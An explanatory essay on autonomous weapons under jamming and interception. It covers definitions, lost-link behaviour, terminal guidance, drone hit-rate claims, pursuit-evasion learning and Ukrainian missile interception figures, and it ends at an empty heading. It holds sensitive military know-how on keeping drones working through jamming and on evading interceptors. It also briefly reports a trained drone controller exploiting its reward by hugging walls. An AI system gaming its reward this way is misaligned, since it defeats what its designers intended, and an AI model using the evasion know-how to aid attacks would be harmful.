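# Autonomous weapons that resist jamming, interception and shutdown: reliability and human control without machine sentience

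## Autonomous weapons, countermeasures and human control: the basic terms

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, after a person activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Guns that shoot down incoming missiles and drones that hunt radars have worked this way for decades. More recently, small attack drones have had to fly through heavy radio interference, and some of their makers have enabled them to finish an attack on their own. A weapon that is hard for an enemy to stop may also be hard for its owner to stop, even if it cannot think or feel.

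In June 2025, in an operation named Spiderweb, Ukraine sent quadcopter drones against airfields deep inside Russia. Human operators picked the final groups of targets on their screens. According to Just Security's policy commentary *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, each drone could also adjust its flight path after losing the pilot's radio signal, identify and rank targets by computer vision, and detonate on impact. Suppose one such drone loses its radio link on its final approach to a parked aircraft. Its software keeps finding the target in each new camera image and steering towards it until the drone hits. If a rescue crew ran onto the tarmac a second after the link failed, the pilot could not stop the strike.

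In terminal guidance, a weapon uses its own sensors to steer in the final part of its flight. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "last mile targeting" for the role of AI in weapons that have only limited autonomy or that lose contact with their operators. Pilots flew early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, by hand until the final dive. Terminal guidance then took over and could pursue the chosen target even without a data link.

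### A definition by function

Under the US Department of Defense's definition, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone activates it, it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. ("Engage" means attack.) Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and find much the same wording in definitions used by the Red Cross and by campaigners against such weapons. It defines autonomy by function and doesn't specify what kind of machinery performs that function.

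Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that navies mount on warships, entered service in 1980. It runs an entire engagement without operator input, from searching for a target to checking whether the target has been destroyed (Sari, 2026). Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to attack), has been able to detect and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s. The Russian V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence has described as autonomous, reportedly uses AI to perceive, select and attack targets where radio control is impossible. All three at least arguably fit the definition. Only the V2U's reported abilities require AI in Wood and colleagues' sense, which includes learning from data. A gun can track a missile using radar and fixed rules, and a receiver can home in on a transmission, without such AI. Lundgren and Wood allow that even purely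 mechanical weapons can be autonomous, and they include landmines.

The Spiderweb drone, by contrast, probably falls outside the definition. People chose its target groups, so the Pentagon would class it as semi-autonomous, a label for weapons that attack only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. Surviving the loss of a radio link and selecting targets are therefore separate properties, and a weapon can have either without the other. Phalanx, for example, selects targets but sits a few metres from its crew.

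### Where the definitions part

The standard definition is very broad. Lundgren and Wood object that it groups landmines with armed drones and, read literally, could also include attack dogs, soldiers and chatbots that spread propaganda. They also point out that the word "can" excludes a weapon that has broken down, since it cannot select anything. Their own definition covers machine-based weapons that identify, select and engage targets "if properly functioning". This condition is useful for weapons under attack, because a drone is still the same kind of weapon after an enemy disables its sensors.

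Others have defined autonomy much more strictly. British military doctrine in 2017 reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and the same document declared that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood suspect that this declaration explains the strict definition. The Ministry of Defence has since replaced the document with a somewhat softer one. In 2022, the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed that an autonomous weapon is an artificial agent that can at least change its own internal states to pursue a goal, and may also be able to change its own rules.

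Lundgren and Wood raise two objections to Taddeo and Blanchard's definition of autonomous weapons. The first is that an agent is something one can hold responsible, which no present machine is. This is largely a disagreement about the word "agent". The second is that a weapon that rewrites itself could never pass the legal review required before its use, so all autonomous weapons would be illegal by definition. This goes too far, because Taddeo and Blanchard make self-modification optional, and a change of internal state may be only an updated estimate of the target's location, which any tracking device makes.

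Official texts differ on whether to classify a weapon by what it can do or by what its users let it do. A UN group of governmental experts adopted a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons on 4 September 2026, its chair later told a preparatory meeting for the Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In an unofficial UN transcript from the days of the adoption, the chair explains that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole paragraph and that the purpose of the design is irrelevant. A bill in the U.S. Congress would instead define a semi-autonomous weapon by what someone intends it to engage, and would let it find, track and identify potential targets by itself.

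The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril show the difference. They can reportedly carry out an entire mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on each target. On the chair's reading, that ability makes them autonomous weapons. Just Security bases its classification on the operating procedure and describes a potentially autonomous weapon that is operated as a semi-autonomous one. Neither label indicates whether engineers have built the weapon to hold fire when it gets no answer from the operator, which is what matters once the link fails.

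Whether a weapon counts as autonomous also depends on how specifically a person chose the target. The UN chair distinguished between weapons sent against a particular formation that military planners have picked out and weapons that pick their own targets from a class of objects. The second kind counts as autonomous. Just Security tests the equivalent American distinction with a swarm of drones launched at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The Pentagon's directive does not make clear whether drones that then search for single tanks are still carrying out the commander's choice. This question will come up more often the longer a weapon flies without contact.

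Delegations also disagree over single words in the definition. Reaching Critical Will, a group that follows the UN talks, lists Brazil, Norway and Switzerland in its *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* among the delegations that wanted to drop "lethal", arguing that lethality is an effect of a weapon and not a feature of it. According to the group's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, when the chair put "identify" back beside "select and engage" for the 2026 session, he had to address a worry that the extra verb would narrow the category. The adopted wording, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, includes both "identify" and a reference to loss of life. These refinements matter little for questions about stopping a weapon, and the broad functional definition is adequate for them.

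### Three ways to stop a weapon

An enemy can stop a weapon by cutting off the signals it depends on or by destroying it. The weapon's owner can also order it to stop.

A countermeasure is anything the other side does to stop, blind or divert a weapon. Jamming drowns a radio or sensor signal in noise so that the receiver cannot use it. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. Jamming a drone's satellite navigation leaves it without a position fix, while spoofing gives it a wrong position, and the drone may fly on as normal. Lundgren and Wood point out that many such attacks cover an area rather than target a single aircraft. The other kind of countermeasure is shooting the weapon down, and one response is to send more weapons than the defence can hit.

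The owner can stop a launched weapon with a recall, an order to abandon its attack. A recall requires a working link and a way for the weapon to verify that the order came from the owner, because otherwise an enemy could forge one to stop the attack. If the weapon receives no signal, it follows its lost-link rule, a programmed instruction such as to turn back, circle, land or continue. An enemy can defeat the attack by jamming alone if the rule is to turn back. If the rule is to continue, jamming does not stop the attack, but it still blocks a recall.

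### Automatic, autonomous, goal-directed, sentient

A drone that flies on through jamming can look determined, and the vocabulary encourages the impression. Four words need separating.

An automatic device gives a fixed response to a trigger, as a mine does to a footstep. In engineering, an autonomous device carries out a task without anyone directing it at the time. Philosophers and lawyers use "autonomy" to mean a free agent's power to make its own choices, and mixing the two senses causes much confusion. The Red Cross found no clear technical distinction between automated and autonomous systems, so Lundgren and Wood treat autonomy as a matter of degree.

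Behaviour is goal-directed if it corrects itself towards an outcome, whatever produces the correction. A missile following a turning aircraft repeatedly measures how far off course it is and reduces the error, so it also recovers if something pushes it aside. The control theorist Panos Antsaklis, whom Lundgren and Wood cite, holds that every autonomous system has goals and a control mechanism for reaching them. By this criterion a mine is not autonomous, although it meets the standard definition of an autonomous weapon. The Spiderweb drone is goal-directed in its last seconds but is not an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

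Sentience is the capacity to have experiences such as pain or pleasure. None of the official definitions mentions sentience, and a weapon does not need it to measure an error and steer to reduce that error. Philosophers dispute how much agency goal-directed behaviour involves, but a weapon may keep flying after it loses a signal whichever view is correct.

### Reliability, predictability, controllability

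Engineers build or train a weapon to satisfy a specification, which may be a set of rules, a description of the target, or an objective. The weapon is reliable if it does what the specification requires. It is predictable if people can foresee what it will do, and controllable if people can change or stop what it does.

A well-made landmine is reliable, but it is neither predictable nor controllable in use. It explodes whenever enough weight presses on it, as its makers specified, but the soldier who lays it cannot foresee who will set it off or in which year, and cannot deactivate it from a distance. Knowing the rule the mine follows is little help to someone who has to judge a particular attack. The news outlet Anews similarly notes that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. Tests that establish reliability do not remove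 this uncertainty.

Controllability comes in two forms. Under the experts' draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states were to ensure that people can deactivate such weapons in time, "and/or" that the weapons carry mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Deactivating a weapon from outside requires a communications link. A self-destruct timer works without one, but it cannot be adjusted in response to what its owner learns after launch. The final report kept human control and judgement as a requirement but dropped references to predictability and reliability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Many states and campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", a disputed standard under which people must understand and influence a weapon's use of force well enough to answer for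 it.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the military reason for building autonomous weapons is that they are expected to work where communications are poor or absent and traditional systems may fail. A recall order is also least likely to arrive in those places. If engineers build a weapon that an enemy cannot stop, its owner may be unable to stop it either. That depends on whether an order can reach the weapon by a route that the enemy can neither block nor imitate. Without such a route, it depends on how much of the owner's control people can build in before launch.

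## How a weapon keeps working when it is jammed

A remotely piloted attack drone can depend on three kinds of signal. A radio link carries the pilot's commands to the drone and the camera picture back to the pilot. The drone calculates its position from signals broadcast by navigation satellites. Its sensor, usually a camera, picks up light or heat from the ground and the target.

When commands stop arriving, the pilot can no longer correct the drone's course, and the drone follows its lost-link rule. When only the video feed fails, the pilot can still send commands but cannot see their effect. Losing satellite navigation hardly affects a pilot who steers by camera over familiar ground, but a long-range drone on a programmed route loses its position fix and drifts off course.

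Terminal guidance stops working if the weapon's own sensor fails, and bad weather can cause this even without enemy interference. A reporter for the German broadcaster DW watched a Ukrainian crew abort a test of a German AI-guided drone after the sky clouded over and the pilot had trouble navigating. The crew hit a truck on its next attempt and credited the better weather.

### Why the link fails just before impact

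A radio signal weakens as it spreads out. In free space, a transmitter of power P delivers P/(4πd²) to each square metre at distance d, so doubling the distance cuts the strength to a quarter. If an operator and a jammer transmit with equal power, the jammer's signal at the drone is stronger by the square of the ratio of their distances. With the operator 10 km away and the jammer 1 km away, the jammer's signal is (10/1)² = 100 times stronger. With the jammer 100 m away, it is (10/0.1)² = 10,000 times stronger, so even with a hundredth of the operator's power, its signal would be 100 times stronger.

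A drone attacking a protected vehicle usually flies away from its operator and towards the jammer, so the jamming gets stronger relative to the operator's signal as the drone approaches. A March 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 m. Russian units also run larger installations that jam much wider areas.

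The calculation applies to the drone's receiver, which receives the commands. The pilot's receiver, which receives the picture, is about 10 km from both the drone and the jammer. If their transmitters were equal, the two signals would arrive there at roughly equal strength, and the jamming may still ruin the picture.

The operator can also lose the link in the last seconds of flight without any jamming, because hills and buildings come between the drone and the transmitter as the drone descends.

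### Keeping the operator connected

One response is to harden the radio link. In spread-spectrum transmission, the sender spreads the signal over a wide band or hops between frequencies in a pattern that the receiver shares. If a link hops among 100 channels, a jammer that cannot predict the pattern has to cover all of them, which leaves a hundredth of its power in each. Suppose that, without hopping, a jammer 1 km from the weapon produces a signal 100 times stronger than the operator's at the receiver. Hopping cancels that advantage, but at 100 m the jammer's signal is still 100 times stronger. A directional antenna also helps by favouring signals from the operator's direction.

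The American manufacturer Skydio learned the value of frequency hopping in Ukraine, where Russian jammers cut the communications and range of its X2 drone. The X2 used fixed frequencies because the military requirements behind it dated from wars in which jamming was rare. According to CSIS, Skydio staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine while developing a successor that resists jamming. Another American company, Shield AI, successfully flew its V-BAT reconnaissance aircraft against seven powerful jammers at a Ukrainian test range. The V-BAT had both a hardened link and software for navigating without GPS, so the test does not show how much the link contributed.

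Some drones replace the radio link with optical fibre. The drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies, and commands and pictures travel through it as light, which radio noise cannot disturb. Russia fielded such drones first, in spring 2024, and Ukraine soon followed, according to the Association of Old Crows, a professional society for electronic warfare. CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia’s Battlefields* reports that their use surged that autumn, particularly around Kursk. The Dispatch gives the cable's length as up to 10 to 20 km.

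The cable's length is also the main limitation. Soldiers told CEPA that the drones take long to prepare and that discarded cable wraps itself around vehicle wheels. The cable also tears easily. Defenders have turned to physical means, and the Atlantic Council lists barriers, radar tripwires, acoustic sensors and, as a last resort, shotguns.

With a hardened link or a cable, the pilot stays in contact with the drone. If he sees a civilian walk into view, he can turn the drone away, as long as the connection holds and there is enough time.

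### Flying without outside signals

The remaining response is to make the weapon need fewer outside signals. The operator's role then depends on which signal the designers replace.

Inertial navigation replaces satellite navigation. Instruments on board measure the drone's accelerations and rotations, and a computer uses them to estimate how far it has travelled and in which direction. This method needs no outside signal that an enemy could jam, but small errors accumulate. A constant error a in the measured acceleration produces a position error of ½at² after time t, so an error of 0.01 m/s² puts the estimate off by 18 m after one minute and by 1.8 km after ten.

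A jammed drone can correct drift in its estimated position by comparing its camera image with stored satellite pictures of the ground. Ukrainian long-range drones need a method like this to cross a belt of electronic warfare systems about 60 km wide along the Russian border. CSIS reports that their routes usually have more than 1,000 waypoints, which planners choose to avoid air defences. Matching images depends on visible landmarks, so it is harder in fog, in darkness and over open sea.

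A drone can navigate without satellites and still leave the decision to attack to a person. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that has struck many Russian oil refineries, flies parts of its route on its own, but according to CSIS an operator mainly handles the final approach. Some short-range drones have a simpler aid, a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction through a jammed zone until the pilot regains control.

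With target lock, the drone steers itself towards a target the pilot has chosen. In a demonstration that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law gave CSIS, the pilot finds a moving truck in the video and flips a switch, and a red square appears around the truck. One algorithm then tracks the truck from image to image, another flies the drone towards it, and a neural network keeps refining the truck's outline. A comparable system, the VGI-9, lets the pilot make small corrections during the dive while the link works. If the link fails, the drone continues on its own.

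Velhan, citing Le Monde, reported in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* that The Fourth Law's system takes over from the pilot for the last 400 to 500 m. This is longer than the radius of the portable jammers, so the pilot can choose a target before the drone enters the jamming. At an assumed 100 km/h, a drone covers 500 m in 18 seconds, during which the pilot may be unable to call off the attack.

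### Following a target and choosing one

A drone with target lock follows an object that a person picked. Operators also choose the targets of Russia's Tyuvik attack drones, which can then strike on their own, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Under the functional definition, such a weapon is not autonomous, even if it flies its last half-kilometre without any link.

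With onboard target selection, a person supplies an area and a description of what to attack, and the software searches for a match. An expert whom the news agency UNN interviewed for *Without GPS and constant communication* in September 2026 described a version in which the operator guides the drone to the target's area and, if contact then fails, the drone looks for the target and identifies it independently. This meets the definition because nobody has confirmed the particular object that the drone will hit.

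Recognition software can help a pilot choose a target or select one itself, and an observer on the ground could not tell which had happened. The Ukrainian company ZIR System sells a module that detects and locks on to objects from about 1 km away, including tanks, infantry, civilian cars and minivans. If such software draws boxes on a screen and the pilot picks one, the pilot has chosen the target, although the software has influenced the choice. If it sends its best match straight to the flight controls, the software has selected the target.

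The boundary is also less firm than the two descriptions suggest. Suppose a pilot locks on to a truck, the link fails, and the truck disappears under trees. Then two similar trucks come out. If the drone can reacquire a lost target, its software has to choose between them, which is a small selection the pilot never made. This will happen more often as trackers get better at coping with interruptions.

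### Hit rates with and without terminal guidance

The most quoted figures for machine-vision guidance come from a March 2025 CSIS report, which says that autonomous navigation in the final approach raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. The report supports these figures with the agreement of several interviewees from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies. They were in a position to know, but some make or sell these systems, and their agreement is weaker evidence than a trial in which the same crews flew comparable missions with and without the guidance would be.

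The size of the gain also depends on the skill of the pilot used for comparison. Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap first-person-view drones (the pilot sees through the drone's camera) typically succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, while highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. A rate of 70 to 80 percent would be 1.4 to 2.7 times that of the highly skilled pilots. CSIS's own summary, "three to four times", fits a starting rate of about 20 percent. The gain would be at least sevenfold if the starting rate were 10 percent.

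The success rates also depend on what counts as a success and as an attempt. Operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", within which the drone will probably hit a tank somewhere but may miss its weak points. Leaving out drones that crash before they can lock on to a target would overstate the success rate of guided drones. CSIS adds that a guided attack often needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This may be the same estimate in another form rather than separate confirmation, since a 12 percent success rate implies about eight drones per hit and a 75 percent rate implies 1.3.

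DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports preliminary data from one brigade, where hit rates rose from 20 to 80 percent with The Fourth Law's module, which costs about $70. This agrees with the top of CSIS's range, but the two reports may not be independent, because The Fourth Law was among the companies that CSIS interviewed.

Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), a summary of a Forbes article, quotes "Michael", who led the Typhoon drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard, as saying that his unit had tried automatic guidance a couple of times with "quite inconclusive" results. He said the system could lock on only to a target that stood out clearly from its background, and he disputed the developers' claim of an 80 percent hit rate. That was in March 2025, and the software may have improved since.

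A person steers a fibre-optic drone all the way to its target, and radio jamming doesn't affect it. A commander in Ukraine's Azov unit put the chance of a hit with these drones at 50 percent, according to IMechE, the British engineering institution. If he is right, much of the improvement over ordinary radio-controlled drones may come from not losing control, and less from the software's steering. One commander's estimate cannot establish this, and his crews and targets may have differed from those behind the other figures. Terminal guidance very probably helps average crews who attack distinct targets under jamming, but the fourfold gain remains a claim by people close to the technology.

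### What field reports from 2026 describe

The spread of terminal guidance is better documented than its accuracy. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 percent of the nearly two million it built that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, told Breaking Defense (2025) that she estimated the military wanted at least half of the drones it would buy in 2025 to have AI guidance. Her estimate describes the military's aim and doesn't show how many of these drones were delivered.

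By July 2026, the military journalist David Axe described the change as largely complete. His article *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) reports that short-range drones got AI targeting on a large scale from 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026. From that spring, the fixed-wing drones repeatedly struck Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles from the front.

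People still did most of the flying and chose most of the targets. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reported in June that pilots flew the drones manually up to the target, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last part of the flight. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that all systems then on the battlefield "largely" had a human in the control loop. UNIAN quoted him in *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which relays a Business Insider article.

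Testimony suggests that weapons that navigate, detect, select and strike without a pilot are in use, but rarely. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* (2026) is the fullest account of onboard target selection, based on more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts. It concludes that no weapon yet does all four without a pilot. But one interviewee, a developer for the National Guard who goes by "Walrus", said that both sides already had the capability and that it was "not widely employed". He expected adoption to grow within 18 months. Ukrainian intelligence's description of the Russian V2U also contradicts the article's conclusion.

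Poor reliability is one reason for the rarity. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that during trials at the front, human pilots often saw targets that the recognition software missed. The founder of the German company Lancelot Systems said its model identified Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty. Unlike the hit rates above, this percentage measures how strongly the software matches an image to a category, so a drone can be 80 percent "certain" of a vehicle and still miss it or hit the wrong one.

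### Does better jamming push armies towards autonomy?

Vitaliy Goncharuk, who runs a company that develops autonomous systems, argues in *Chasing True AI Autonomy* (2025) that if an army cannot count on a data link or GPS, "the only option" is to give the machine enough intelligence to operate alone. Clayton Swope of CSIS drew a similar conclusion a year earlier in *Bring on the unstoppable rise of thinking war machines*. He argued that jammers will sometimes block the link whatever engineers do, so the American military will eventually need machines that decide for themselves what to destroy.

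Jamming favours weapons that do not depend on radio, and over short distances these need not be autonomous. Armies have also responded to jamming with drones guided through fibre-optic cable, which keeps a person in control until impact. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) reports that 32 percent of Ukrainian drones and 24 percent of Russian ones used cable in April 2026. The source is weak and the exact shares are doubtful, but nobody disputes that both armies use such drones widely.

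Cable cannot reach convoys 150 miles behind the front, so jamming is a stronger reason for autonomy there, but it is not the only one. The Hornet, a mid-range attack drone with target lock, connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, and UNIAN notes that steep dives and hard manoeuvres sometimes break the connection. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds between a drone and its pilot, during which a truck at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 m.

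Pilots are also in short supply. Their basic training takes at least three months, according to a soldier cited by Goncharuk, whereas CSIS found that people can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. For these reasons, armies would want terminal guidance even without jamming.

Jamming creates real pressure for onboard target selection when it covers a wide area. A small jammer on the target vehicle breaks the link after the pilot has seen and chosen the vehicle, so target lock is enough to complete the attack. Wide-area jamming can cut the picture before the pilot has found anything to lock on to. Beyond the reach of a cable, the army must then find a link that gets through, give up the attack, or let the weapon search by itself.

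The expert who described independent searching to UNN also warned that an error during a 200 km flight could make a drone a danger to friendly troops or civilians. Valle says full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable for the military. The record up to autumn 2026 supports the claim that jamming drives autonomy in terminal guidance, but armies seldom use the capability they have for autonomous target selection.

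Swope also expects that if Russia and China have weapons that need no radio link, they will probably be more willing to jam as much of the radio spectrum as they can, which would make remote control less useful to everyone else. This is plausible, but for now an army that still flies most of its drones by radio cannot jam everything without grounding its own. The commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces has said that Ukrainian jamming already interferes frequently with Ukrainian drones.

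## How a weapon avoids being shot down

If a weapon needs no radio link or satellite signal, a defender has to deceive its sensors or hit it. Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026), in *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, go further and call jamming and spoofing ineffective against autonomous drones. They studied an interceptor drone that catches its target in a net. Anything the defender launches has to reach the same point as the weapon at the same moment.

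### Interception as a pursuit

Sailors know that if another ship stays on the same compass bearing while the distance shrinks, the two ships will collide. An interceptor can use this rule to hit its target. It is on a collision course if the line of sight, the straight line from the interceptor to the target, keeps its direction while the range closes. If that line rotates, the interceptor must turn or it will miss.

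Most missiles that home in on aircraft steer by some version of a law called proportional navigation:

a = N × V × ω

Here a is the sideways acceleration that the guidance computer commands, V is the closing speed, ω is the rotation rate of the line of sight in radians per second, and N is a constant that the designers choose. With N = 3, a closing speed of 1,000 m/s and a rotation rate of 0.01 radians per second, the commanded acceleration is 30 m/s², about three times the acceleration of gravity. The computer does not need to work out where the target is heading, and it commands less acceleration as the interceptor turns and the line of sight rotates more slowly.

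The law responds only to rotation that has already begun. If the target turns shortly before the two would meet, the interceptor's sensor has to register the change, its computer has to distinguish the change from noise, and its fins have to swing the body round. Meanwhile, the interceptor flies on towards the old meeting point. The less time it then has to correct its course, the harder it must turn. If the turn requires more than its maximum acceleration, the interceptor misses even though its computer gives the right command. If the target had made the same turn earlier, the interceptor would have had time to correct.

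Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026) explains that the PAC-3, the most capable interceptor that Ukraine fires from its American Patriot batteries, has to collide with the incoming warhead. It therefore can't tolerate a small miss, as an interceptor that explodes near its target can.

### Four grades of evasion

The simplest evasive weapon flies a route that planners fixed before launch. Its software contains nothing about interceptors, so it makes any planned turns whether or not anyone is shooting at it. Its makers and planners can foresee the whole path, apart from wind and steering errors, but the enemy cannot as long as the route stays secret and planners don't reuse it too often.

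In a triggered manoeuvre, the software runs a stored response when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The software may represent only that something is approaching from behind. Its makers know what the weapon will do but not when or where it will do it. A friendly aircraft that produces the same reading could also trigger the manoeuvre.

A more sophisticated weapon could follow the solution of a pursuit-evasion game. The American mathematician Rufus Isaacs set out the theory in his book *Differential Games* (1965). In his best-known example, the driver of a fast car with a wide turning circle tries to run down a slower pedestrian who can turn on the spot. The analyst writes down how each side can move and what each can observe, and then looks for a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. If T is the time until capture, p a strategy for the pursuer and e one for the evader,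 the solution (p₀, e₀) satisfies

T(p₀, e) ≤ T(p₀, e₀) ≤ T(p, e₀)

for every other p and e. The right-hand inequality is the useful one for a weapon: if it follows e₀, no pursuer can catch it sooner than T(p₀, e₀), whatever the pursuer does.

Here the software explicitly represents the interceptor's position, speed and turning limits. Once the makers specify an interceptor, they can calculate the weapon's path against it, but the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that model. Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, note that classical solutions rely on assumptions about dynamics and information. The guarantee may fail against an interceptor that turns more tightly than the analyst assumed.

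In reinforcement learning, the strategy comes from training rather than from a person's derivation. A neural network controls a simulated drone through a huge number of chases, and a training algorithm adjusts the network so that it collects more reward, for instance for each moment the drone survives. The result is a policy, a function from observations to commands. In the experiment by Gavin and colleagues, the policy receives the drone's own velocity and orientation, the opponent's relative position and velocity, and the distances to the walls and the ground. It outputs thrust and rotation rates. Anything it has learned about pursuers is stored across its numerical weights, not in a written plan.

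Whether or not such a policy counts as an agent, its makers have no short rule for predicting what the drone will do in a situation they haven't simulated, even though they can replay any single flight exactly in simulation and collect statistics over millions of flights.

### What learned evaders do outside their training

*AgilePE* (2026) trained pursuers and evaders by self-play, in which each side learns against the other. Against a pursuer that followed a simple script, the trained evader learned to exploit how slowly its opponent turned, without a programmer pointing out this weakness. Delay creates the same weakness in a guided missile.

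Training against a live opponent has its own problems. Gavin and colleagues gave both drones identical manoeuvring abilities and let them learn together. The pursuer first specialised in catching a clumsy evader. When the evader improved, the pursuer caught far fewer until it found a new approach, and this cycle repeated several times. The evader also exploited the reward by flying close to the walls, where the pursuer risked a penalty, so the designers had to penalise the evader for doing this. The final pursuer had specialised in agile targets. It outperformed standard guidance methods against them but failed against a target that simply hovered, which is the easiest evasion to foresee.

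In *Evader-Agnostic Team-Based Pursuit Strategies in Partially-Observable Environments* (2025), pursuers also did worse whenever they met an opponent they had not trained against. A module that guessed the opponent's type and switched policies improved results when the pursuers had started with the wrong policy, but worsened them when they had started with the right one. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues trained each side against a population of earlier opponents, which reduced forgetting. They then tested the policies in 42 flights on real drones weighing about 40 grams, with no further training on the hardware.

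That is good evidence that learned pursuit and evasion can work outside the simulator. However, the flights took place in a small arena between vehicles of equal ability, and both policies received their opponent's position and velocity as inputs. A weapon would have to estimate these with its own sensors, against an interceptor whose abilities its makers may not know. Most of the failures above involved pursuers, but an evader trained in the same way could fail against an unfamiliar pursuer for the same reason.

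### The fall in Ukraine's interception rate

The most widely reported figures on evasion in war concern Russia's Iskander-M, a ground-launched ballistic missile, and the air-launched Kinzhal. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that Ukraine had intercepted 37 percent of Russia's ballistic missiles in August but only 6 percent in September, although Russia launched fewer that month. The missiles now followed a normal trajectory before diving steeply or manoeuvring, according to the Financial Times passage quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia modified its missiles to evade Ukrainian air defence* (2025).

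Yurii Ihnat, the spokesman for Ukraine's air force, said that it had become harder to calculate where the interceptor would meet the missile, which fits the pursuit problem (Tyshchenko, 2025, *Ukraine's Air Force explains why Patriot systems have become less effective*). He also said that missiles were arriving from several directions, which a single radar cannot cover. This second difficulty would exist even if every missile flew a regular path.

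Manoeuvre alone does not easily explain the timing. The American Special Inspector General's *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2025), quoted in TWZ's *Ukraine’s Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles*, already attributes Patriot's difficulties to changed trajectories and manoeuvres. That report covers April to June, and Ukraine's interception rate then rose over the summer. Russia may have made a further change in September, but the public record doesn't establish it.

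*Iskander*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, gives interception figures for a longer period. Ukraine intercepted 20 of 128 Iskander-M missiles and their North Korean counterparts (16 percent) from the start of 2025 until the summer, 67 of 179 (37 percent) from June to September, and 14 of 78 Iskanders (18 percent) from 1 to 24 October. Much of the fall was therefore a return to the earlier rate after an unusually good few months. Estimates for those months also differ, with Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, giving 44 percent for August.

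Ukraine intercepted nothing in 36 of the 50 attacks from June to September, while six engagements accounted for 52 of the 67 interceptions. One or two nights can therefore change a monthly figure a lot. Many attacks also hit places that none of Ukraine's six Patriot batteries protected, so the lack of interceptions there is not evidence of how the missiles flew. But RUSI finds a downward trend in interception since about 2024 in places that had a battery.

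According to the paper, a steeper trajectory and better decoys are plausible causes, but larger coordinated salvos are an unconvincing one. The paper also casts doubt on the manoeuvre explanation, because the PAC-3 has hit much faster targets in tests. An older Patriot interceptor that Ukraine also uses may cope less well. Manoeuvring probably did make the missiles harder to hit, but the drop from 37 to 6 percent does not measure how much harder.

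The figures from 2026 depend even more on the supply of interceptors. In January, Ukraine's air force said it had shot down 14 missiles aimed at Kyiv in an attack with 18 ballistic missiles, according to Tiền Phong's *Quan chức Ukraine nói hệ thống Patriot bắn hạ 14 tên lửa*. On the night of 5 July, Ukraine stopped none of 23 Iskanders. The Straits Times' *Ukraine now struggles to intercept ballistic missiles, data show* reports a Bloomberg analysis showing that interception rates improved around the times Ukraine announced new Patriot deliveries. At the end of August, Ukraine shot down seven Iskander-type missiles in one night, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Resumes Intercepting Russian Iskander-M/KN-23 Missiles* (2026).

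Between September and late November 2026, Ukraine intercepted 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) gets its 8 percent by dividing this by an outside group's estimate of 331 launches. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, in *Війна безпілотних систем* (2026), counted only about 150 ballistic missiles by mid-November, which would put the rate nearer 17 percent, though its count may leave out hypersonic missiles. The sources blame the low rate on empty launchers, which a missile can get past without any ability to evade interception.

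### Attack drones that dodge interceptors

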